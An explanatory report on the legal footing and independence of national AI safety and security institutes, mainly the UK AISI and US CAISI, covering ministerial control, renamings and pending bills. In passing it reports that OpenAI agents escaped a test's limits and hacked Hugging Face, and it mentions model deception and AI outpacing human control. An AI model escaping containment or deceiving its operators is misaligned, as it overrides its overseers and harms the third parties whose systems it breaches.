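# The legal status and independence of national AI safety and security institutes

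## What AI institutes are, and what legal footing and independence mean

An AI institute is a public body or office that tests and studies advanced AI models for a government. The UK set up the first one in November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. Most institutes can examine a model and advise ministers about it, but cannot order its developer to do anything.

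AI institutes mainly test frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. Staff often test a model before its release to learn whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it might deceive the people operating it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK institute, listed three functions: these evaluations, basic research on AI safety, and a voluntary exchange of information among companies, governments and the public. The paper also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

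A year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found much the same pattern in the UK, the US and Japan, whose institutes were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They also noted the institutes' role in technical standards and in cooperation between governments. The EU AI Office was the exception because it both tests models and enforces the EU's AI Act.

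Institutes use their test results to advise governments. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament that, in the UK institute's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute's view, as reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

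The national AI institute model spread from an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. The US announced its own institute that November, Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU launched its AI Office at about the same time as Japan's institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the UK body as the template for those in the US, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. In early 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and widened its remit to cover AI-enabled cyber threats.

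The legal arrangements of these bodies vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists by ministerial decision. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no statute of its own, though bills in Congress would give it one. The Japanese and Canadian institutes depend on the organisations that house them, while legislation names the Korean institute and the EU AI Office.

### Legal footing

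A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it or sets its tasks or powers, so that only a further act can remove them. Alternatively, a minister, a president or a commission can create or change a body by executive decision, without a vote of the legislature. This route is attractive because it is fast. The British taskforce went through three names and a change of purpose in seven months. Ministers could make these changes without a vote, and could reverse them the same way.

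A body's legal footing is often partial. An act can guarantee that the body exists but leave its budget to a minister, or assign it a task without giving it the right to see the documents the task requires. It therefore helps to check separately whether each protection is in law.

Many institutes also have a host body, which is the ministry, agency or research organisation that employs their staff and holds their money. Whoever runs the host has power over the institute, even where the institute's founding document provides for its independence.

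### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from outside direction that legal texts give a body. Actual independence is the degree to which the body acts without outside direction in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, make this distinction for regulators. By their definition, an agency loses independence when politicians threaten it or offer it inducements, and also when its staff take politicians' preferences into account unasked, a kind of influence that leaves very little trace.

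Researchers disagree about how closely formal and actual independence go together, partly because actual independence is hard to observe. Hanretty and Koop used two proxies for it: how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and how long heads lasted on average. They studied regulators in seven sectors and seventeen Western European countries, and found that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence. The rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a decision also mattered.

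Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report a much weaker link between formal and actual independence. They compared 16 regulators, whose actual independence Maggetti had scored on factors such as contacts with politicians, job moves between the two sides and outside influence on budgets. The relationship was weakly positive, but its standard error (0.43) exceeded the estimate (0.37), and formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more freedom than their legal texts provided for, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had less.

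Sixteen cases are too few to show that law makes no difference, and turnover of agency heads reveals only the cruder forms of interference. The two studies are consistent with the view that legal protection makes independence more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Why a statute does not settle the matter

A body can have either statutory footing or independence without the other. An act of Congress created the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, but the same legislation has the Secretary of Commerce act through the agency's director. Congress would have to vote to abolish the agency, but the Secretary can tell it what to do. Less visible arrangements have the same effect. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad discretionary powers, meant for unexpected events and not for regular use. A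 body can work under such a clause for years without interference and still have no defence if a minister invokes it.

By contrast, the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the UK's National Audit Office and audits government spending, gets both legal footing and independence from statute. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the holder of that post "complete discretion" in carrying out its functions.

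AISI has neither legal footing nor independence in law. It is close to government by design. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her holding both posts shows that the institute was built to serve the government of the day, and no statute keeps the two at a distance. It is not evidence that ministers ever altered a test result.

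The remaining combination is independence without a statute, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a well-documented example. The OBR produces the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances, which the Treasury used to make. The Chancellor launched it in interim form on 17 May 2010. The terms of reference, printed in the OBR's *Pre-Budget forecast* (2010), barred the Treasury from intervening in the OBR's decisions, promised the OBR full access to data and let it choose what to publish. It issued forecasts on 14 June, 22 June and 29 November that year. The act that put it on a statutory footing did not receive Royal Assent until 22 March 2011 (*Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes*), so for ten months its independence depended on little more than the Chancellor's commitment.

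The National Audit Office twice examined whether the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was independent in those months. The second report was *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010). The auditors used six tests, including control over resources, access to data and autonomy over publication. Their first examination had concluded that the OBR arrived at the key assumptions behind its June forecasts independently. In the second, they found that the OBR's three-member committee had held over 40 meetings to challenge officials' figures, and they saw documents showing specific challenges it had made.

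The OBR's record has some flaws. Its secretariat still belonged to the Treasury, and the OBR's future budget of £1.75 million a year depended on a letter from the Treasury's most senior official. In July 2010, *Independence of OBR called into question* (O'Grady, 2010) reported that MPs had accused the OBR's first head, Alan Budd, of "naivety" for releasing employment figures just before a difficult session of Prime Minister's Questions. They objected to the timing, which seemed to suit the government. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired Parliament's Treasury Committee, thought the episode had done real damage to the OBR's early reputation.

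In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility*, Budd, Dicks and Parker (2010) advised firmer arrangements, with Parliament sharing in appointments and the OBR moving out of the Treasury building. The Treasury Committee (2010) called for a statute, which followed in 2011. The Act required the OBR to publish its reports and lay them before Parliament, and gave it a right of access to the government information it reasonably needs. The terms of reference had already promised nearly the same, so little changed in daily practice, but a Chancellor could no longer withdraw the promise alone. The Act also requires the OBR to act consistently with guidance in the Treasury's Charter for Budget Responsibility, although the Charter may not prescribe its forecasting methods.

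### Independent of whom?

Both ministers and the companies whose models it tests can put pressure on an AI institute. An institute may be independent of ministers, be independent of companies, or have regulatory power, which is the legal authority to make companies do things. It may have any one of these three without the others.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes its forecasts independently of ministers but has no regulatory powers, and its 2010 terms of reference did not allow it to comment on the merits of individual policies. The EU AI Office has enforcement powers but is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a testing team inside a ministry paid for all its own access to models, it would owe the AI companies nothing, but it would have no power over them and would not be independent of its minister.

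AISI's founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. This gives it some reason to be tactful about a company's current model if it wants access to the next one. Araujo and colleagues record the same worry among critics of the early institutes, whose closeness to industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. A legal power to demand models would reduce AISI's dependence on companies but not its dependence on ministers.

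Gilardi's index of formal independence counts an agency's regulatory powers as a component, while Hanretty and Koop treat powers as a separate feature. Hanretty and Koop's approach suits AI institutes better, because Gilardi's index would give an office with strong powers over companies a higher independence score even if a minister could dismiss its head at will.

### Six questions to ask of any institute

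Formal independence breaks down into practical matters, each of which names somebody who could put pressure on the body.

1. **Who can close or move the body?** Moving it counts because a new host brings new managers and perhaps new priorities.
2. **Who can direct its work?** This covers orders to start or drop a project as well as orders about findings.
3. **Who can dismiss its head?** A removal protection, meaning a rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons or by a stated procedure, narrows the answer.
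4. **Who can cut its money?** A minister may leave a body's legal status alone and halve its staff.
5. **Who can refuse it information?** For AISI the answer so far is the companies.
6. **Who can stop it publishing?** The letter of 30 November 2026 is a weak test, since the Prime Minister wanted it out. The telling case would be a letter he wanted to keep private.

Gilardi and Maggetti list dismissal, the source of the budget and the power to overturn decisions among the standard measures of formal independence. The National Audit Office's tests of the OBR covered direction, resources, information and publication. Neither list includes closure. An auditor can judge whether a forecast was independent without considering whether the forecaster will exist next year, but for a body that rests on an executive decision, closure may be the most important of the six.

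### A monitor of government AI power

So far the government has appeared as the institute's owner and client, but it could also be the subject of the tests. A monitor of government AI power ("the monitor") would be a public body that measures and reports how far a government's use of AI concentrates power in the hands of those in office.

For example, the monitor might report what share of police decisions, such as whom to stop or hold in custody, an AI system makes without an officer's review, and how fast that share is growing. Or it might report that one ministry has exclusive access to a frontier model that Parliament, the courts and the opposition cannot use, and describe what the ministry does with it.

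The monitor is hypothetical, and none of the six institutes is known to have this task. AISI's founding paper raises related concerns. In the foreword Michelle Donelan, then the responsible minister, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", and the planned evaluations included effects on democracy. But the functions it lists concern what models can do and how they affect society. Under the paper's plans, government departments would get technical support in understanding AI systems. AISI tests models that companies agree to lend it, whereas the monitor would need police logs and procurement contracts from the same government that pays its staff.

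## The UK institute, which exists by ministerial decision

No act of Parliament created AISI or sets out its tasks. Ministers set up the taskforce in April 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ("the science ministry"). When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it stayed in the ministry as a directorate, one of the units that make up a department.

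A directorate is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name. An AI company that makes an agreement with AISI therefore makes it with the government. Courts also treat a decision that an official makes on a minister's behalf as the minister's own, under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case.

AISI's staff have some protection as civil servants. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to have a code that demands honesty and objectivity, which would give a scientist good grounds for refusing to alter a test result. But the code must also require civil servants to assist the government of the day, so a scientist could hardly cite it to refuse an order to stop a line of testing.

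### How the UK creates and closes public bodies

A directorate is the least formal of the four main types of public body in British central government.

| Form | How it begins | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | A minister or senior official sets it up inside a department | The department closes or merges it | AISI |
| Executive agency | A minister sets it up inside a department, with its own chief executive | A minister closes it | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency |
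| Non-departmental public body | Usually an act, sometimes a royal charter, a company registration or a minister's decision | For a body that an act created, normally a further act or an order that Parliament approves | Office for Budget Responsibility |
| Non-ministerial department | Usually an act, which puts a board or office-holder in charge instead of a minister | Usually a further act | UK Statistics Authority |

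Turning AISI into an executive agency would make interference easier to see, because such agencies publish their own accounts and a document describing their relations with their department. It would not make AISI harder to close, because an executive agency is still legally part of its department. Officials use "arm's-length body" for executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments, so a promise to put AISI at arm's length would not necessarily be a promise to establish it by statute.

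Parliament has given the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a young body that funds high-risk scientific projects, much stronger legal protection than AISI has. The agency exists under a 2022 act that bars ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years, to give long projects time to produce results. AISI began in 2023, and a minister could have closed it at any time since.

### The new name and priorities of February 2025

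Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State in charge of the science ministry, changed AISI's name and emphasis on his own authority. He announced the decision in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025): "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute." A written statement informs Parliament of a decision and does not lead to a vote.

Kyle wrote that the team would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office, and closer cooperation with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

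Kyle was only partly right that the new name merely described what the staff had always done, because the priorities in his statement omit the evaluations of effects on democracy that the founding paper had planned. AISI's directors still formally reported to the Secretary of State, but the Home Office probably gained some influence over AISI's programme because it was now a partner in part of the research.

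Kyle used the authority that any minister has to decide what a directorate works on. Nothing in this episode suggests that he interfered with a finding. But that authority would be enough to damage a body that monitors government AI power, because a minister who could not change its conclusions could still move its staff to another subject.

### The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and announced the abolition of the science ministry within days. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Phenomenal waste of time'* that the first critics had spoken up by 21 July. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where the ministry's work would go. The business department took on science and innovation, and an enlarged culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. AISI, AI strategy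 and the adoption of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the Prime Minister.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government, and the first expert reactions as divided. AISI, however, moved closer to the Prime Minister. Until July it belonged to a separate department led by a Secretary of State, but its host is now the Prime Minister's own coordinating department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet but does not run a department. In September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, addressed him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. In November, Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

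A shorter line of command helps AISI's warnings reach the Prime Minister, but it also means that no other senior minister has a departmental reason to defend AISI. The Cabinet Office now leads AI adoption across the civil service, so if AISI ever tested the systems that departments use, it would be checking its own host's programme.

A prime minister can rearrange departments this quickly because British law attaches relatively few functions to particular ministries. Most acts give powers to "the Secretary of State", which in law is a single office that several ministers hold at the same time, and any of them can use the power. If an act names a different minister, or if property and contracts have to change hands, the monarch can make an order on ministers' advice under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. A transfer order normally stands unless the Commons or the Lords votes to annul it.

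Moving the staff is even simpler, because the 2010 Act gives management of the civil service to the Minister for the Civil Service, a post that the Prime Minister holds. AISI had no statutory functions to transfer, so the decision to move the institute did not need a transfer order, although some of its contracts and equipment may have needed one.

The speed of the change caused problems. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old ministry still had nowhere to go (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). AISI had a destination from the first week, probably because Burnham values it highly. A less favoured unit with the same legal status could have waited for months.

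### Promises of a bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, the annual statement of its legislative programme. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes both promises and notes that no such legislation had followed by October 2026.

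The government had also promised, in its reply to a report by the Commons science committee, to put AISI itself on a statutory footing. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said that a consultation would come "shortly", according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers, so even the promised act might have left companies free to refuse access. ControlAI, a campaign group, cites another promise of statutory status, in the government's response to a plan for AI growth, and a statement by Kyle that Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory.

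Parliament instead passed a narrower law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found in October that ministers had not yet used this power.

By the autumn of 2026 ministers were speaking much more cautiously. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

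On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said that developers build the best models first in the US and then in China, and that Britain might lose access to them if it passed such a law. "That would be counterproductive," he told the BBC (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

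Reynolds's objection was about duties on companies, so it does not apply to an act that would only protect AISI from ministers. That part of the 2024–25 promises seems to have lapsed without a minister giving a public reason.

### "Guardrails for growth"

Reynolds was answering, among others, the committee of MPs that examines his department. In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). At the first hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, on a panel with senior government officials.

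The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party, so the report is not simply the opposition's view. The MPs called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise and credited its success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. They wanted the government to protect both.

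They also set out where voluntary cooperation falls short. It does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI had perfect access, a developer could still release a model that AISI had concluded was dangerous.

The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework. Several bear directly on AISI's position:

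- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
- no compulsory reporting of incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

To fill the gaps, it proposed targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The MPs accepted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Reynolds later used this fact to argue against legislation, but the MPs concluded from it that the UK needed both domestic powers and an international agreement.

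The committee was clear that the government, which answers to Parliament and takes advice from researchers, should judge how much risk is acceptable. AISI fits this arrangement as a source of evidence, while others hold the power to act. The arrangement makes sense for risks that companies create, but it would not work for the monitor, because the government would be deciding how much of its own concentration of power was acceptable.

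### The letters of November 2026

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham eleven days after the committee reported. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, again with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The AISI web page announcing the letter still described the institute as part of the science ministry, four months after Burnham had announced the ministry's break-up.

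The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. He also sent the committee a two-page letter of his own that day, and the government released it as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

The institute's warning was an assessment, and Burnham made the commitments. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham offered four principles for an international agreement: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. He also said the UK would put AI at the top of the agenda when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

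This gave AISI new tasks. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and make its expertise available to other countries. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement placed no legal duty on companies to accept the offer and did not change AISI's status. The verification would be independent of the companies, but AISI would still answer to the Prime Minister.

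### Should AISI have a statute?

An act of Parliament could give AISI, or another body, power over companies. It could also protect AISI from ministers by guaranteeing its existence, its choice of tests and its right to publish. British debate has mostly been about power over companies. The arguments for leaving AISI as it is look different depending on which kind of act is proposed.

Speed is the most obvious of those arguments. Kyle could add a criminal misuse team without waiting for a bill, which is an advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI. But a body that starts quickly can still be given a statute later, as the Office for Budget Responsibility was, and an act for AISI could guarantee a few protections without prescribing its research programme.

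Recruitment matters too, because AISI competes for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. *Guardrails for growth* treats its access to talent as something the government must protect. A reorganisation might unsettle staff, and waiting for a bill might unsettle them more. Still, good researchers presumably care about pay, interesting work and access to the best models, and AISI does not have to remain a directorate to offer these. A non-departmental public body can employ its own staff outside the civil service, and an act could give it freedom over pay. Such a body might also attract people who worry that a minister will redirect their work.

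Supporters of the present arrangement also point to AISI's closeness to decision-makers. Computer Weekly reported that Narayan described the institute as a way of building "scientific capability inside government". The November letter is good evidence for this view, since the Prime Minister read from it to Parliament within a day of receiving it. A more distant body might struggle to get such attention. But a body can also gain influence by doing a task that government cannot do without. The Office for Budget Responsibility is established by statute, yet chancellors can hardly ignore it because it produces the official forecasts.

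The argument about trust is harder to assess. Companies may be more open with an adviser than with an enforcer, and Reynolds fears that compulsion would drive them away. But voluntary cooperation has not always given the institute access. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that the Commons science committee had raised concerns about reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In September 2026, Burnham was asked in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). A legal demand might not have worked either, since a foreign company could respond by keeping its model out of Britain.

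The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in AISI's founding paper that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to keep AISI within the state, but not to deny it a statute. The domestic intelligence agency MI5 operated without one for eighty years until the Security Service Act 1989, and kept its access to secret information afterwards.

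The main argument for giving someone legal power over companies is that AISI can find a serious danger and be unable to act on it. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI's role is only to advise, and that people who think it already provides the necessary protection misread that role. The case for legal power grew stronger in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

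Even those who want legal powers disagree about who should hold them. ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain. A separate regulator would let AISI remain a scientific adviser to which companies can speak freely, although they might speak less freely if they expected AISI to pass on what it learned. Combining the two would keep scarce expertise in one place but give companies a stronger reason to hold back. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggested that a new regulator might eventually be needed, but noted disagreement about whether to create one soon, because the science and standards were still immature.

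The immaturity of the science is a fair objection to writing detailed technical rules into law, but a much weaker one to an act that protects AISI from ministers, because such an act need not mention any particular test or model. The better objection is that AISI has done well without one. It has survived three prime ministers and a change of governing party, and Burnham publicly credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. But all three prime ministers wanted the institute to exist, and its work on companies' models gave them little reason to feel threatened. A body whose reports embarrassed the Prime Minister could not count on the same support.

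## The US centre and the bills that would write it into law

CAISI is an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Like the British institute, it exists by executive decision and has no statute. American legislators have gone much further than British ones in drafting one. Their bills would make CAISI harder to close, and some would give it or a new regulator real power over companies. But the detailed bill texts from summer 2026 do very little to protect the centre from the Secretary of Commerce.

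### An office inside a statutory agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the country's units of measurement and helps industry agree on technical standards. The Secretary of Commerce draws power over NIST from a 1950 reorganisation plan as well as from NIST's own statute. The plan gives him nearly all the functions of the department's officers and agencies and lets him delegate them to whichever official he chooses.

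Some of NIST's work on AI has a statutory basis. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to support research and standards for trustworthy AI, and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act does not mention a centre for testing frontier models. Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary of Commerce, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under the department's general powers. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, which gave NIST a list of tasks but did not create the institute, so the institute carried on after President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

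### The new name and mission of June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Congress had no part in the decision. That same week, the Senate Commerce Committee was trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* led with that attempt and mentioned the institute's new name in its subtitle.

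Lutnick also changed the centre's mission. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its role as the industry's main contact in government. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House also asked CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

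Peter Kyle had made a similar change in Britain four months earlier, also without a vote. The American change went further by requiring CAISI to advocate for the industry whose models it tests.

### Could the Secretary close CAISI?

A Secretary who wanted to close CAISI would face few legal obstacles. The yearly appropriations acts for the Commerce Department have long required it to give the appropriations committees of both chambers 15 days' notice before reprogramming money (shifting it from one use to another) to end a programme or to move or rename an office. The committees can object, and a prudent Secretary will listen because they write next year's budget. But they cannot forbid the change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not veto executive decisions without passing a law.

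Employment rules would slow a closure. Federal staff who lose their jobs in a reorganisation are normally entitled to 60 days' notice, and some have a right to another post, but these rules would not keep a team of testers together.

The courts would probably not protect CAISI either. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), families sued after the Indian Health Service ended a programme that treated disabled children in the Southwest in order to use its staff elsewhere. Congress knew about the programme but had never expressly authorised it or set money aside for it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges could not review how an agency divides up a lump sum, and that statements in committee reports about how to spend the money do not bind the agency. CAISI is in much the same position, because Congress has mentioned it in the explanatory statements that accompany appropriations acts, which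 are guidance and do not have the force of law.

A president can also leave CAISI open and give the work to someone else. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. No statute reserves this kind of work for CAISI.

### The bills that would codify the centre

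Attempts to write the US centre into statute began before it was named CAISI. Senators introduced the first Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, and a committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. A new version followed in February 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would write CAISI into statute and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the US and its competitors. The American Leadership in AI Act of April 2026 would also write the centre into statute.

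Two texts from the House of Representatives, both from June 2026, contain more detail. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it and took its text about CAISI from the Future of AI Innovation Act. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is a shorter bill that the House science committee advanced the same month. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the same initials.

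| Clause | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Host body | NIST | Not specified beyond the Secretary's duty to establish the centre |
| Who appoints the director | The Secretary, through an under secretary | The Secretary |
| Fixed term | None | None |
| Removal protection | None | None |
| Who appoints the staff | The Secretary | The Secretary |
| Power over companies | None | Licensing of private auditors; referral of cases to the Attorney General |
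| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | The director must publish periodic summaries of audits, with redactions |
| Yearly report to Congress | From the Secretary | From the director |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

Under either text, the Secretary would appoint the director and could dismiss the director at any time, because in American law an official who appoints a subordinate can normally also remove them. The Secretary would also appoint the rest of the staff, so a director who wanted to hire a team to investigate an awkward subject would need the Secretary's cooperation.

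The two texts differ on where the centre should sit. The AI Security and Innovation Act places it in NIST, so the Secretary of Commerce would probably need a new act to move it elsewhere. The bill allows him to study whether the centre should become a separate agency of the department, and any such study must go to Congress within 30 days. The Great American AI Act draft does not name NIST as the host, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes the centre only as part of the Commerce Department. The Secretary could therefore move it out of NIST without anyone's approval.

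#### Tasks

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from the US and from foreign adversaries, look for security weaknesses, support voluntary standards, and compare American and foreign progress. The draft Great American AI Act lists 27 duties, including testing models, labelling synthetic images, and identifying occupations that need training in AI.

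A duty to evaluate would stop a Secretary from ending all testing, which Lutnick could do today, but the Secretary could still limit it considerably. Neither bill specifies how many models the centre must test, how soon, for which dangers, or in what depth. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the director and the under secretary define a frontier system, and they could define it narrowly. A director who followed the Secretary's wishes could satisfy the statute with a few superficial tests.

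Both texts also require the director to consult the White House science office, the Secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies, though the director does not have to follow their advice. The director gets a place in any White House process on AI policy and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access is the most useful protection in either text because it lets the director bypass a Secretary who would prefer not to pass on bad news, although the assessments still go to the President's own staff.

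#### Reports and expiry

Who reports to Congress is a small difference between the two bills, but it could matter in practice. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the Secretary writes the yearly report, so he decides how to describe the centre's priorities and its shortage of staff. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director reports to the same two committees. A director whom the Secretary can dismiss will presumably word the report carefully, but legislators would at least have the director's own report and could ask about it at a hearing. Both reports must cover emerging capabilities that affect national security, but neither has to include the results of individual tests.

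Sunset clauses, which set a date for a law to expire, weaken the guarantee that an institute will continue to exist. The Great American AI Act draft would protect CAISI for three years, whereas the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has ten years of protection from closure. After three years, CAISI would again depend on the Secretary's goodwill unless Congress passed another act. A sunset clause can reasonably be defended in a field that changes this fast, because it forces Congress to look at the law again, but it also lets opponents remove the protection by blocking a renewal, without voting to abolish the centre.

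### The proposals of December 2026

Three more ambitious proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER as a bipartisan bill on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as part of the wider framework of the Great American AI Act. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the main powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, not to CAISI. This official would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license the private organisations that assess them.

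Under the July bill, the Secretary would appoint the new under secretary. Normally, the President appoints the department's under secretaries and the Senate has to confirm them. Confirmation lets senators question a candidate in public and extract promises about independence. The bill would remove that check for an official who would regulate some of the richest companies in the world.

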